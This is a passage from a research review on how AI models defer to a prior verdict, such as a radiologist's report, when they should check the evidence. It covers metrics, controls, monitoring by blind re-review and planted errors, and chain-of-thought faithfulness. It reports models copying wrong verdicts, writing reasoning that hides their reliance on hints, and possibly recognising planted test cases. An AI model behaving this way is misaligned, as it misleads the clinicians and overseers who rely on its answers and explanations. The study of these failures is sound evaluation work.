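| Evidence effect | A(e, v) ≠ A(e′, v) | all cases |
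| Correction rate | v ≠ t and A(e, v) = t | cases with v ≠ t |
| Induced-error rate | v ≠ t, A(e) = t and A(e, v) = v | cases with v ≠ t and A(e) = t |
| Negative flip rate | A(e) = t and A(e, v) ≠ t | all cases |

The verdict effect doesn't show the direction of the change. GPT 5.2, which flagged less code after reading "VULNERABLE", could have the same verdict effect as a model that followed the label. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, avoid this by counting only movement toward the label. They take the probability of the answer the label supports with the label shown, subtract that answer's probability in the blind condition, and treat a negative result as zero. Neither measure shows whether the model was wrong to follow the verdict.

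The evidence effect does not measure whether the new answer fits the new evidence. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* addresses this by swapping each X-ray twice, once for an X-ray with the opposite correct answer and once for an X-ray with the same correct answer. The score is the share of answers that change after the first kind of swap minus the share that change after the second, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers after the first kind of swap and 22% after the second, a difference of about 31 points.

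On a yes-or-no question, a model that contradicts every verdict corrects 100% of the wrong ones, so the correction rate needs to be reported with the share of right verdicts that the model overturns. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses the same term for the share of a model's own wrong answers that the model fixes on a second attempt, which doesn't show whether the model would contradict someone else's verdict.

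The induced-error rate leaves out every case that the model got wrong by itself, so it can rest on very few cases. In the chest X-ray benchmark MC-CXR, Lee and colleagues used 240 X-rays, but each model answered only between 20 and 86 of them correctly in the blind condition.

The negative flip rate comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which used it to measure the new mistakes a model makes after an update. It includes mistakes unrelated to the verdict. Because it is a share of all cases, it stays small when wrong verdicts are rare, no matter how often the model follows them.

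### How overall accuracy can hide the loss

Suppose the radiologist reads 900 of the hospital's 1,000 X-rays correctly. In the blind condition, the model is right 80% of the time, both on the X-rays she read correctly and on those she got wrong. When it sees her verdict, it is right 95% of the time when she is right and 55% of the time when she is wrong.

| | Right answers, blind | Right answers, verdict shown |
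|---|---|---|
| 900 cases with a right verdict | 720 | 855 |
| 100 cases with a wrong verdict | 80 | 55 |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 | 910 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, so an ordinary benchmark would show an improvement, but the correction rate falls from 80% to 55%. (In the blind condition, the correction rate is the share of her mistakes on which the model's own answer is right.) A program that only repeated her verdicts would score 90% and correct none of her mistakes, so a model could achieve most of the apparent improvement without looking at any films.

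The result also depends on how many wrong verdicts the benchmark contains. Showing the same model the verdict raises its overall accuracy if more than 62.5% of verdicts are right and lowers it if fewer are. If half the verdicts were wrong, accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%.

The model's disagreements with the radiologist are more often right when it sees her verdict. In the blind condition, it contradicts her 260 times and is right in 80 of those cases (31%). When it sees her verdict, it contradicts her 100 times and is right in 55 (55%). A hospital with little time to follow up disagreements might prefer to show the model the verdict, but it would need the correction rate to know that it was losing 25 of the 80 correct disagreements.

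The totals only narrow the induced-error rate to between 31% and 56%. At least 25 of the 80 correct blind answers must have become wrong, and up to 45 could have if the model also fixed all 20 of its own mistakes. The same model's negative flip rate could be as low as 2.5%, because the 25 errors are divided by 1,000.

For this reason, *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) recommends recording a model's answer to every case before and after it sees an earlier answer. If p is accuracy beforehand, c the share of wrong answers that become right, and g the share of right answers that become wrong, then accuracy changes by exactly (1 − p)c − pg. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with a Mistral model's worked solution to each. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from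 84% to 67%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right ones to wrong. Showing an earlier answer can therefore help or harm, depending on which model gave it and which model sees it.

### Controls

Adding a verdict to a prompt also adds text, which might change the answer by itself. A *placebo* field, such as an irrelevant number in the same format, tests for this. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their prior-score experiment had no such field. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues included placebos. In their test with one question per X-ray, swapping the X-ray changed 10.3% of answers with no report, 8.2% with neutral prose of the same length as the report, 7.1% with standard clinical phrases, and 1.4% with the report. Extra text therefore accounts for two or three points of the nine-point drop.

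Tapwal and colleagues combine several controls in a test where an AI judge compares two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. The judge sees the summaries with no author labels, true labels, swapped labels, an impressive but uninformative badge, or swapped labels followed by the true ones. The last condition shows whether the judge recovers after learning that the labels were wrong. These labels don't rate the summaries, but the same design would work with labels that give a verdict.

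Asking a model to revise its answer can itself change the answer. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it worked without outside help and 100 when it also saw material from another model, so only the additional 72 failures can be attributed to that material.

The planted wrong verdicts should also include both false positives and false negatives. If all of them were false "no collapse" verdicts, LLaVA-Med-7B would have a perfect correction rate simply because it always answers yes. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for chip designs, found that the reviewers rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends measuring both kinds of error on matched designs.

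The errors need to be plausible, since models reject absurd ones more easily. For each X-ray in MC-CXR, a radiologist chose one clinically believable wrong finding and rewrote the note to name it, leaving details such as location and severity unchanged. Even carefully invented errors may differ from the mistakes people make. The chip-design study found that artificial bugs had concealed how often reviewers missed bugs, and it advises using real defects where possible.

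Researchers also need a source of truth other than the earlier verdict, or a model that copies the verdict will score 100%. Even an independent source can distort the results if it is poor. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimated what share of the AI reviewers' rejections would be of correct code if a tenth of all programs were faulty. For the same reviews, the estimate was 59% using one set of labels and 35% using another.

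Shah and colleagues tested judges on outdated internet standards, using the publisher's index as the ground truth and adding controls for errors caught by luck. For every answer that cited a replaced standard, they wrote a twin dated to when the citation was still correct. A judge that objects to anything old would catch the error but also wrongly reject the twin. They also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. This mattered because Claude Opus 4.5, with both documents and no record, objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never on the ground that the standard was out of date.

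The answer format can prevent a model from reporting an error it detected. Shah and colleagues later let the judges state that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had caught one of 24 errors with the incomplete record, reported a conflict in 14 of them. GPT-5.5 did so in two and Claude in none, so the earlier lack of this option explains many of Gemini's failures to report errors but few of the other models'.

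### Counting cases instead of calls

Repeated calls on the same case do not increase the sample size. To find the standard error for a paired comparison, the researcher averages the repeats for each case under each condition, takes the difference between the two averages, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons, with a further correction when cases come in related groups, such as several questions about one patient.

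In the prior-score experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged only 20 texts, but the researchers made 8,000 calls in each condition. The average score it gave fell by 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.14 when they resampled texts. The spread of the scores suggests that treating the calls as independent would have given a much narrower interval, about 0.66 to 0.76. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations make this kind of mistake, with standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

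The correction rate is harder to measure precisely than overall accuracy because wrong verdicts are scarce. With 1,000 cases, the hospital could estimate the overall accuracy of 91% to within about 2 points either way, but the correction rate of 55% only to within about 10 points, because only 100 of the cases have wrong verdicts. A benchmark can include extra wrong verdicts to fix this, as long as it reports the results for right and wrong verdicts separately.

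Results from small samples also depend heavily on which errors are included. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Claude caught 11 errors from the documents alone, but missed one of them when shown the incomplete record. In the main experiment, which removed different entries from the record, it missed eight of the 17 it had caught from the documents alone.

### Why a low evidence effect does not prove copying

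A model's answers can stay the same for several reasons when the evidence is swapped, and comparing three effects helps distinguish those reasons. Measuring one of the effects, the evidence effect in the blind condition, requires an additional run with the replacement X-rays and no verdict.

| Evidence effect with verdict | Verdict effect | Evidence effect when blind | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
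| Low | High | High | The model can use the evidence but copies the verdict |
| Low | High | Low | The model follows the verdict and could not use the evidence anyway |
| Low | Low | High | The added text distracts the model, whatever verdict it contains |
| Low | Low | Low | The model gives nearly the same answer to everything |

A high figure is meaningful only if the answers follow the evidence, so it is useful to include swaps to a film with the same right answer. A low figure can also result from a weak swap, since two X-rays may show the same finding. And a yes-or-no answer can hide a change in confidence. In Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' first run with reports, a new film changed only 4.7% of the answers, but it moved the model's log-odds of answering yes by more than 0.5 in 32% of trials. The model was not completely ignoring those films, even when its user would have seen the same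 answer.

The first row of the table is the clearest sign of copying, but it does not show that the model reasoned badly, because deferring to an accurate radiologist can be the best policy.

Felizzi and colleagues tested whether a model would hold its answers more firmly when it could base them on an image. They gave the model 60 exam questions, with either the real medical image or a blank one, and then challenged its answers. When told that three specialists disagreed, the model changed 94% of its answers with the real image and 98% with the blank one. When asked only whether it was sure, it changed 63% with the real image and 52% with the blank one. How firmly the model held an answer therefore gave no useful indication of whether the answer came from the image.

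The challenge also turned correct answers into wrong ones. Among the questions that the model had first answered correctly both with and without the image, 100 answers had changed by the end of the conversations, 99 of them from right to wrong.

### What recent benchmarks include

MC-CXR has many of these controls, including correct answers checked against the image. But it never changes the X-ray while keeping the note the same, so it measures how much the verdict affects a model's answer but not how much the evidence does. It also tests each model only once. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues changed both inputs but relied on labels from the reports. A benchmark that combined the two designs would be a clear advance.

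Other medical benchmarks focus on social pressure. In a sample prompt from *EchoBench* (2025), the user shows the model an endoscopy image and mentions that colleagues had agreed on a diagnosis for similar cases. This is weaker than a verdict on the case itself. It also comes from a user in conversation, whereas a report may already be in the file with nobody urging the model to accept it.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer, since it compares spoken pressure with fabricated documents. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B abandoned 77% to 96% of its correct first answers under spoken pressure, depending on the script, and 90% to nearly 100% when given a forged document. But the model had already answered before it received the false claim, whereas a model that finds a verdict in the file from the start may never form its own answer.

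*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) keeps the error the same and changes where it appears. In its opening example, a model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when the claim is in the user's message, but not when it is in the model's own reply. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a claim's source. However, checking this claim requires no outside evidence, so the example cannot show whether a model would examine a scan or a program.

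For code, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes two benchmarks. SEVRA-Bench undoes past security fixes and presents the result with a persuasive description, while MalPR-Bench pairs malicious changes with harmless ones. Unlike these two, the paper's own benchmark uses real mistakes that got past developers. Each change introduced a vulnerability by accident and was merged before anyone reported the flaw. Researchers could show a model the same change with and without a record of its original approval to measure how the model responds to a genuine wrong verdict.

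### Monitoring a model in use

A benchmark result may not hold for a particular hospital's cases, or after the supplier updates the model. One way for the hospital to keep checking is *blind re-review*. The model answers every case as usual, with the earlier verdict included. The hospital then reruns a random sample of cases without the verdict and stores the second answers where clinicians will not see them.

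This comparison can warn of copying even before anyone knows the correct answers. In the 1,000-case example, the model agrees with the radiologist 90% of the time when it sees her verdict and 74% of the time when it does not, so seeing the verdict raises agreement by 16 points. To learn how much of that increase is harmful, an expert who has seen neither the verdict nor the model's answers can examine the cases where the two runs differ. The expert should also examine some cases where the runs match, because the model may make the same mistake as the radiologist in both.

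Removing the report may not remove the verdict, since a chest drain or a test order can reveal what a clinician thought. The verdict is easier to remove when it is a separate field. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), for example, removed only one layer of information from three AI judges' instructions and had them rescore the same responses.

Estimating the correction rate by blind re-review takes a lot of expert time when mistakes are rare. If radiologists err in 2% of cases, an expert must recheck about 5,000 cases to find 100 wrong verdicts. The hospital can avoid this by using *planted errors*. It takes old cases whose answers it has confirmed, replaces each verdict with a wrong one, and mixes the cases into the model's normal work, while keeping the altered files out of patients' records.

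The planted cases should resemble the real ones in difficulty. When Reitich changed the mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems, rates pooled across all the problems could predict accuracy poorly, and separate rates for each difficulty level did better. A monitoring system also needs to be tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent change is a false alarm. The earlier method it adapts also used cases with a known change, which a working test should detect.

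A model might recognize a planted case and check it more carefully than usual. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because published studies of planted verdicts in live use seem to be rare. But models can detect artificial material. In Felizzi and colleagues' experiment, the model remarked on the repeated wording of the challenges in 87 of 120 conversations and pointed out the blank image in 35 of 60 first answers.

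The hospital can reduce the risk that the model recognizes planted errors by rewriting some correct verdicts in the same way as the false ones, so that signs of editing do not reveal which verdicts are false. It can also compare how often the model corrects planted errors with how often it corrects real ones discovered later. If the model corrects 90% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones, either it recognizes the planted errors or they are easier to catch. In both cases, the 90% overstates how often the model corrects real errors.

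A model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested in blind re-review, where it reviews a case a second time without seeing the human verdict. Its first answer is about a real patient with a real verdict, and the hospital can choose which cases to re-review afterward. Only the second run might look like a test.

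## What explanations and internal activity reveal

All of these tests compare at least two runs on the same case, but a doctor who uses a model usually sees only one answer. If the model answers "no collapse" and the report on file has the same finding, she needs to know whether the model would have given that answer without the report. She can look for signs of the report's influence in the model's explanation, and someone with access to the model itself can also look at its internal activity.

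### The hint experiment

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, researchers ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the suggestion probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the suggestion.

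Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the right answers to example questions in a regular pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them.

The resulting explanations can look convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

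In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

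Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose parameters are public and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A professor who is an expert in the subject believes this is the answer | 54% |
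| The question's metadata contains this answer | 70% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79% |

Of the hints, the professor's opinion and the metadata are most like a prior verdict in a file. The models' openness about the hints ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more open.

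These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes", gave 97% for the professor hint instead of 54%. The keyword search counts any mention, while the Claude judge assessed whether the argument depended on the hint. A model can note that a professor favours B and then argue for B as if it had worked the answer out alone. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that his more explicit hints were one reason.

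Some of the switches may also have been due to chance, since Young asked each question only once without a hint. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, where only about 11% of answers changed. If some of those changes had nothing to do with the hint, the 36% in the table is too low.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who can read all the reasoning. By a keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 88% of the models' reasoning traces but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

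### What silence is worth

Suppose a model agrees with the doctor in 100 cases, and in 30 of them it would have answered differently without her verdict. Suppose also that it acknowledges her influence in 54% of those 30 cases, as with the professor hint, and never in the other 70. About 84 answers then contain no acknowledgement, and about 14 of those (17%) still depend on her verdict, compared with 30% of all 100 answers. The share of unacknowledged answers that depend on her verdict rises to 23% at the 29% acknowledgement rate for final answers, and to 30% if the model never acknowledges her influence.

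Models may be especially unlikely to acknowledge relying on a verdict when it is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since most doctors' verdicts are correct, a doctor might rarely see an acknowledgement even from a model that always relied on her verdicts.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it. But a model can copy "no collapse" from a report without any reasoning, so the text that follows can be almost anything without affecting the answer.

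The hint experiment also counts only answers that changed, so it misses cases where a model takes "no collapse" from the report without using the film but would have given the same answer without the report. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such experiments plant one known cue and look for one expected behaviour. A real file may contain a report, a test order and a chest drain, and a search for mentions of the report would miss the influence of the other two.

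### Finding unfaithful reasoning in a single answer

If a model doesn't mention the verdict, a reader might still notice that its argument is a rationalization. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested how well automatic methods do this on reasoning from four models, using 1,303 examples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The best method was to have GPT-4o-mini read the question and the reasoning, without the correct answer, and rate how unfaithful the reasoning was. Its AUROC was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

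The AUROC was 0.83 when the model's answer was right and only 0.68 when it was wrong. Simpler measures, such as whether each step followed from the earlier ones, did no better than chance on wrong answers. This is a serious weakness for catching copied mistakes, because a model that copies a wrong verdict gives a wrong answer.

One of these measures removes individual steps from the reasoning and checks how much the model's answer shifts, on the theory that a faithful answer should depend on its steps. Its AUROC was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to score faithful reasoning as less faithful than rationalization. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again, while a rationalized answer changes when a step is removed.

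The labels in this study are people's opinions of the reasoning, and people can be fooled too. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra question. When given a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the second response would have had no reason to suspect the hint's influence. A stronger AI judge than GPT-4o-mini might do better in general, but not when the written argument has no flaw to detect.

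### Judges that do not mention source labels

The short justifications that AI judges often give with their decisions seem to be even less revealing. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two answers to a factual question or between two short stories. They gave each text an invented label for who wrote it or when, then swapped the labels.

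GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% when the dates were reversed. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as coming from an expert and the other from an unknown source, and 44% when these labels were reversed. Neither model mentioned the labels in its justifications, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

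*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested six judges with six kinds of label and found a few exceptions. The dates appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's justifications for factual answers and 57% of Qwen3's, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, respectively. For stories, the shifts were nearly as large, but the dates appeared in none of Gemma's justifications and only 5% of Qwen's. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and its justifications never mentioned the dates.

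These mention rates are not directly comparable with Young's. They cover all the judges' decisions, including those the label did not affect, so even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence would score well below 100%. The prompt also asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, which gave judges little reason to mention the label. Still, if a label shifts a judge's choices by 30 points and the judge's explanations never mention it, those explanations give users no warning of its effect.

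### Explanations that change when the decision does not

Tapwal and colleagues examined the explanations more closely in their experiment with true, swapped and missing author labels. Most of their tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither text deserved to win. With a simple prompt, the five judges, all small open models, changed 76% to 85% of their decisions when the true labels replaced the swapped ones. (Having the judge record its evidence before choosing reduced this, as the next section explains.)

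They then compared the judge's explanations in cases where it made the same decision with swapped labels as with no labels. They report that the explanations differed greatly, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that some described the summaries in terms that fitted the false labels. If so, a label can shape a judge's stated reasons even when it doesn't change the decision.

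The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers converted the two explanations into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured the angle between the lists. By their formula, a distance of 0.75 means the lists pointed in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe of two short comments on the same summaries. The explanations also changed about as much with true labels or an uninformative badge, so much of the change may be ordinary rewording caused by a different prompt.

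A more relevant measure is the share of explanations that fitted the false label, which was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% for the other three judges. But an explanation can fit one description better than the other even when the judge sees no label, so these figures would need to be compared with the share in the blind condition.

All three studies of judges used labels that name a source or a date, which limits what they show about copying. A judge that sees "written by an expert" still has to decide which text is better, but a model that reads "no collapse" in a radiologist's report already has the answer. Models might also mention a report more often than an author label, because it is normal to cite a radiologist's report in an explanation. Even then, a doctor who read "as the report notes, the lung is intact" would not know whether the model had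 also checked the film.

### Blocking access to the report inside the model

A model's internal activity might show what its explanation leaves out. A language model splits its input into short pieces called *tokens* and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* carries information from one token's position to another. To study at which layers MedGemma-27B takes information from a radiology report, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked most of the attention to the report's tokens from a chosen layer onward. They counted how often a new X-ray changed the model's answer in 400 cases.

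| Condition | Answers changed by a new X-ray |
|---|---|
| Report present, nothing blocked | 1.50% |
| Report blocked from layer 0 onward | 7.75% |
| Report blocked from layer 20 onward | 12.25% |
| Report blocked from layer 22 onward | 14.00% |
| Report blocked from layer 28 onward | 2.00% |
| No report | 12.00% |

Blocking the report early made the model more responsive to the X-ray, while blocking it starting at layer 28 of 62 did almost nothing, probably because the model had already moved the report's content to other positions that the block doesn't cover. The experiment therefore shows roughly when the model reads the report, but not when it reaches an answer.

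As a control, the researchers blocked part of the image instead, which had almost no effect at any depth. In a second control, blocking the question also made answers change more often, but only when the block began between layers 22 and 27, so the 14% peak may partly reflect the model losing access to the question. The evidence is therefore strongest for blocks that begin at layer 20 or earlier. Blocking one layer at a time never raised the rate of changed answers above 2.5%, so no single layer was responsible.

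Even in the early layers, a changed answer is not necessarily a correct reading of the new X-ray. Other interventions also failed. Inserting activity from a run without the report had no greater effect than inserting activity from another patient's case. Pushing the model's activity in a direction meant to make it follow the new X-ray raised the number of answers that matched the new X-ray's label only from 835 to 837 out of 1,721.

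This experiment also can't show whether a particular answer was copied, because it compares runs with and without a block. It helps explain how copying happens, but a hospital able to run it could more easily delete the report and ask the AI system again.

### Where anchors act

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the layers in which anchoring occurs. They first asked a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor, such as 2,500, and then asked for the number itself. They disrupted the model's activity and restored it piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring activity at the anchor's position mattered only before the middle layers, so they concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

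That conclusion rests on one model and ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. It also has the same problem as the blocking experiment. If the anchor's position stops mattering after the early layers, the model may have moved the information elsewhere.

A later study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), found that the depth varies between models. The researchers used 100 questions preceded by an irrelevant number from a slot machine, and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the number's effect on the answer. The most important connections were in the earlier layers in two Llama models, but in the middle and later layers in two Qwen models.

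Training also changed which connections mattered. The top 5% of connections in the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B accounted for about 92% of the anchor's effect in that model. When the researchers instead used the top connections from the instruction-trained version, the figure for low anchors fell to 29%. A monitor that tracks particular connections might therefore stop working after an update. An irrelevant number is very different from a doctor's opinion of the film, so neither study shows where a model would process a real verdict.

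### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity. Unlike the blocking experiment, a trained probe can be used on a single run, so the doctor could in principle use one to tell whether this answer depends on the report.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Some answers matched the hint only when the model saw it, while others would have matched it anyway. The researchers trained probes to tell these two groups apart, leaving out cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint.

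Probes that read the model's internal activity after it had written its reasoning were better at detecting whether it had switched to the hinted answer than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the same reasoning. Other probes, which used only the activity from before the model had written anything, predicted the switch about as well as GPT-5-nano detected it from the complete text. This suggests that the tendency to defer is often detectable before the reasoning begins.

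Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could usually identify the hinted option from the activity of two of the models, even when the model had rejected it. Finding the verdict in a model's activity therefore doesn't prove that the verdict affected the answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also changes the activity that its probes identify and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

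The main doubt about probes is whether they work outside the conditions they were trained in. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for deference on factual questions and probes for deference on matters of opinion each had an AUROC above 0.90 on their own kind of question. When they were tested on the other kind, the score fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

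The only medical result is discouraging. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues trained a probe on MedGemma's activity. Its AUROC was 0.79 on their original patients but 0.46, no better than chance, on 650 new patients from the same collection. A probe trained on exam questions with planted hints could easily do as badly on real radiology reports.

### Recovering the model's own answer

Knowing what the model would have answered without the verdict would be even more useful. On a yes-or-no question, a probe like Mirtaheri and Belkin's would reveal this indirectly, because the only different answer is the opposite one. With more than two options, a probe would have to predict the answer itself. Researchers could train one by running a model on the same cases with and without a verdict, and teaching the probe to use the model's internal activity in the run with the verdict to predict its answer in the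 run without it.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses probes to estimate, at the end of each sentence of reasoning, how strongly the model favours the correct answer over a wrong one that the user suggested. The probes can track this preference as the model reasons, but a preference measured after the model has read the suggestion may already be influenced by it.

A simpler method is to read off the answer each layer would give if it were the last. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried this with MedGemma, but the layers' answers did not reliably match the model's actual answer until layer 46, long after the model had taken in the report. The earlier layers might contain an independent reading of the film, but this method can't recover it.

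For now, an explicit statement that the model relied on the doctor's report gives her good reason to distrust its agreement, but the absence of one isn't evidence that it checked the film. A hospital with access to the model's internal activity could use a probe to choose which answers to rerun without the report. It would first need paired runs on its own cases to train and test the probe, and new paired runs after each update to the model. The hospital would still need the blind rerun to determine whether the verdict had changed the answer.

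## Hiding, delaying or questioning the verdict

A model can't copy a verdict it hasn't seen, so a hospital could give the model the X-ray without the report, or reveal the report only after the model has answered. An easier option is to leave the report in the input and try to make the model more critical of it. None of these remedies requires retraining the model.

### Telling the model to ignore the verdict

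The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two such instructions on a summary that GPT-4.1 marked lower when shown an earlier failing score. One told the model to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision data. The other told it to analyse the text step by step, one criterion at a time, before scoring it. They ran each prompt with and without a prior score, since the instructions might change the marks by themselves.

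| Prompt | Average mark, no prior score | Average mark, prior score shown | Difference | Change in mark per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |

The warning did not reduce the drop. Any prior score still lowered the text's mark by almost half a point, although the size of that score no longer mattered, and a 3.9 had the same effect as a 1.0. With a prior score shown, the warning raised the marks from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised them by about as much when no prior score was shown, so the rise does not mean that the warning removed half of the effect.

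The same warning worked better on the 441 compliance cases, where GPT-4.1 had to choose one of three labels. The table shows how many cases the model got right with no earlier label and with a wrong one. The induced-error rate covers only the 219 cases that the earlier classifier had labelled correctly.

| Prompt | Right, no earlier label | Right, wrong earlier label | Induced-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
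| Plain | 215 | 175 | 10.2% (17 of 167) |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 4.3% (7 of 163) |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 | 13.4% (20 of 149) |

The induced-error rates rest on few cases. But on those 219 cases, the wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68% with the plain prompt, while with the warning it was 74%, a larger difference than chance would explain. On the other 222 cases, the warning worked only partly, since the wrong label still cut the number of corrected mistakes from 66 to 50. Hiding the label did about as well as the warning. Across both sets, GPT-4.1 was right 215 times with the plain prompt and no label, and 213 times with the warning and a wrong label.

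Warning a model that an X-ray report might be wrong had almost no effect. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues put a sentence before the report telling MedGemma-27B that the report might not describe this image and might be wrong. The model changed its answer after 1.5% of image swaps, compared with 1.2% without the sentence and 18.3% with no report. When the new X-ray had a different label, the warned model gave the answer matching the new label only 8% of the time. With another sentence, which said the report described an earlier examination, the model changed its answer after 1.7% of swaps. That sentence worked no better when the report really was older than the X-ray.

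People are not good at ignoring what they know either. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) reviews cognitive bias in the justice system and calls the belief that willpower can remove it an illusion of control. Trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it. Dror recommends controlling what people see and in what order.

### Asking for more reasoning

Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1's marks depend more on the prior score. The effect of each extra point of prior score nearly doubled (last column of the first table). The drop in the average mark when a prior score was shown also grew, from 0.43 to 0.63 points, but this is weaker evidence of harm. It grew only because the mark without a prior score rose, while the mark with one barely changed.

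On the compliance cases, the rise in the induced-error rate could be due to chance. Step-by-step analysis also doubled the number of the classifier's 222 mistakes that GPT-4.1 corrected with the wrong label in view, from 25 to 50. But when GPT-4.1 saw no label, the same instruction lowered its accuracy on the other 219 cases from 76% to 68%. The instruction seems to have changed how GPT-4.1 applied the rules at least as much as how it treated the label.

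Some models are also trained to reason before answering, and users can often adjust this reasoning. In Lopez and colleagues' written cases, it made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less vulnerable to misleading input from a clinician but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also copied less of the clinician's harmful advice when it reasoned. The clinician's input raised the share of harmful steps in its average answer by 15.5 percentage points without reasoning and by 4.5 to 6.5 points with it.

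Reasoning may have helped GPT-5 partly by making it better at the task, since its score on the cases alone rose from 76% to as much as 83%. But it also made the model less likely to change its answer when a clinician openly disagreed. A hospital that turns up the reasoning setting may therefore get a model that follows fewer of its doctors' mistakes but also fewer of their valid corrections.

### Marking the clinician as unsure

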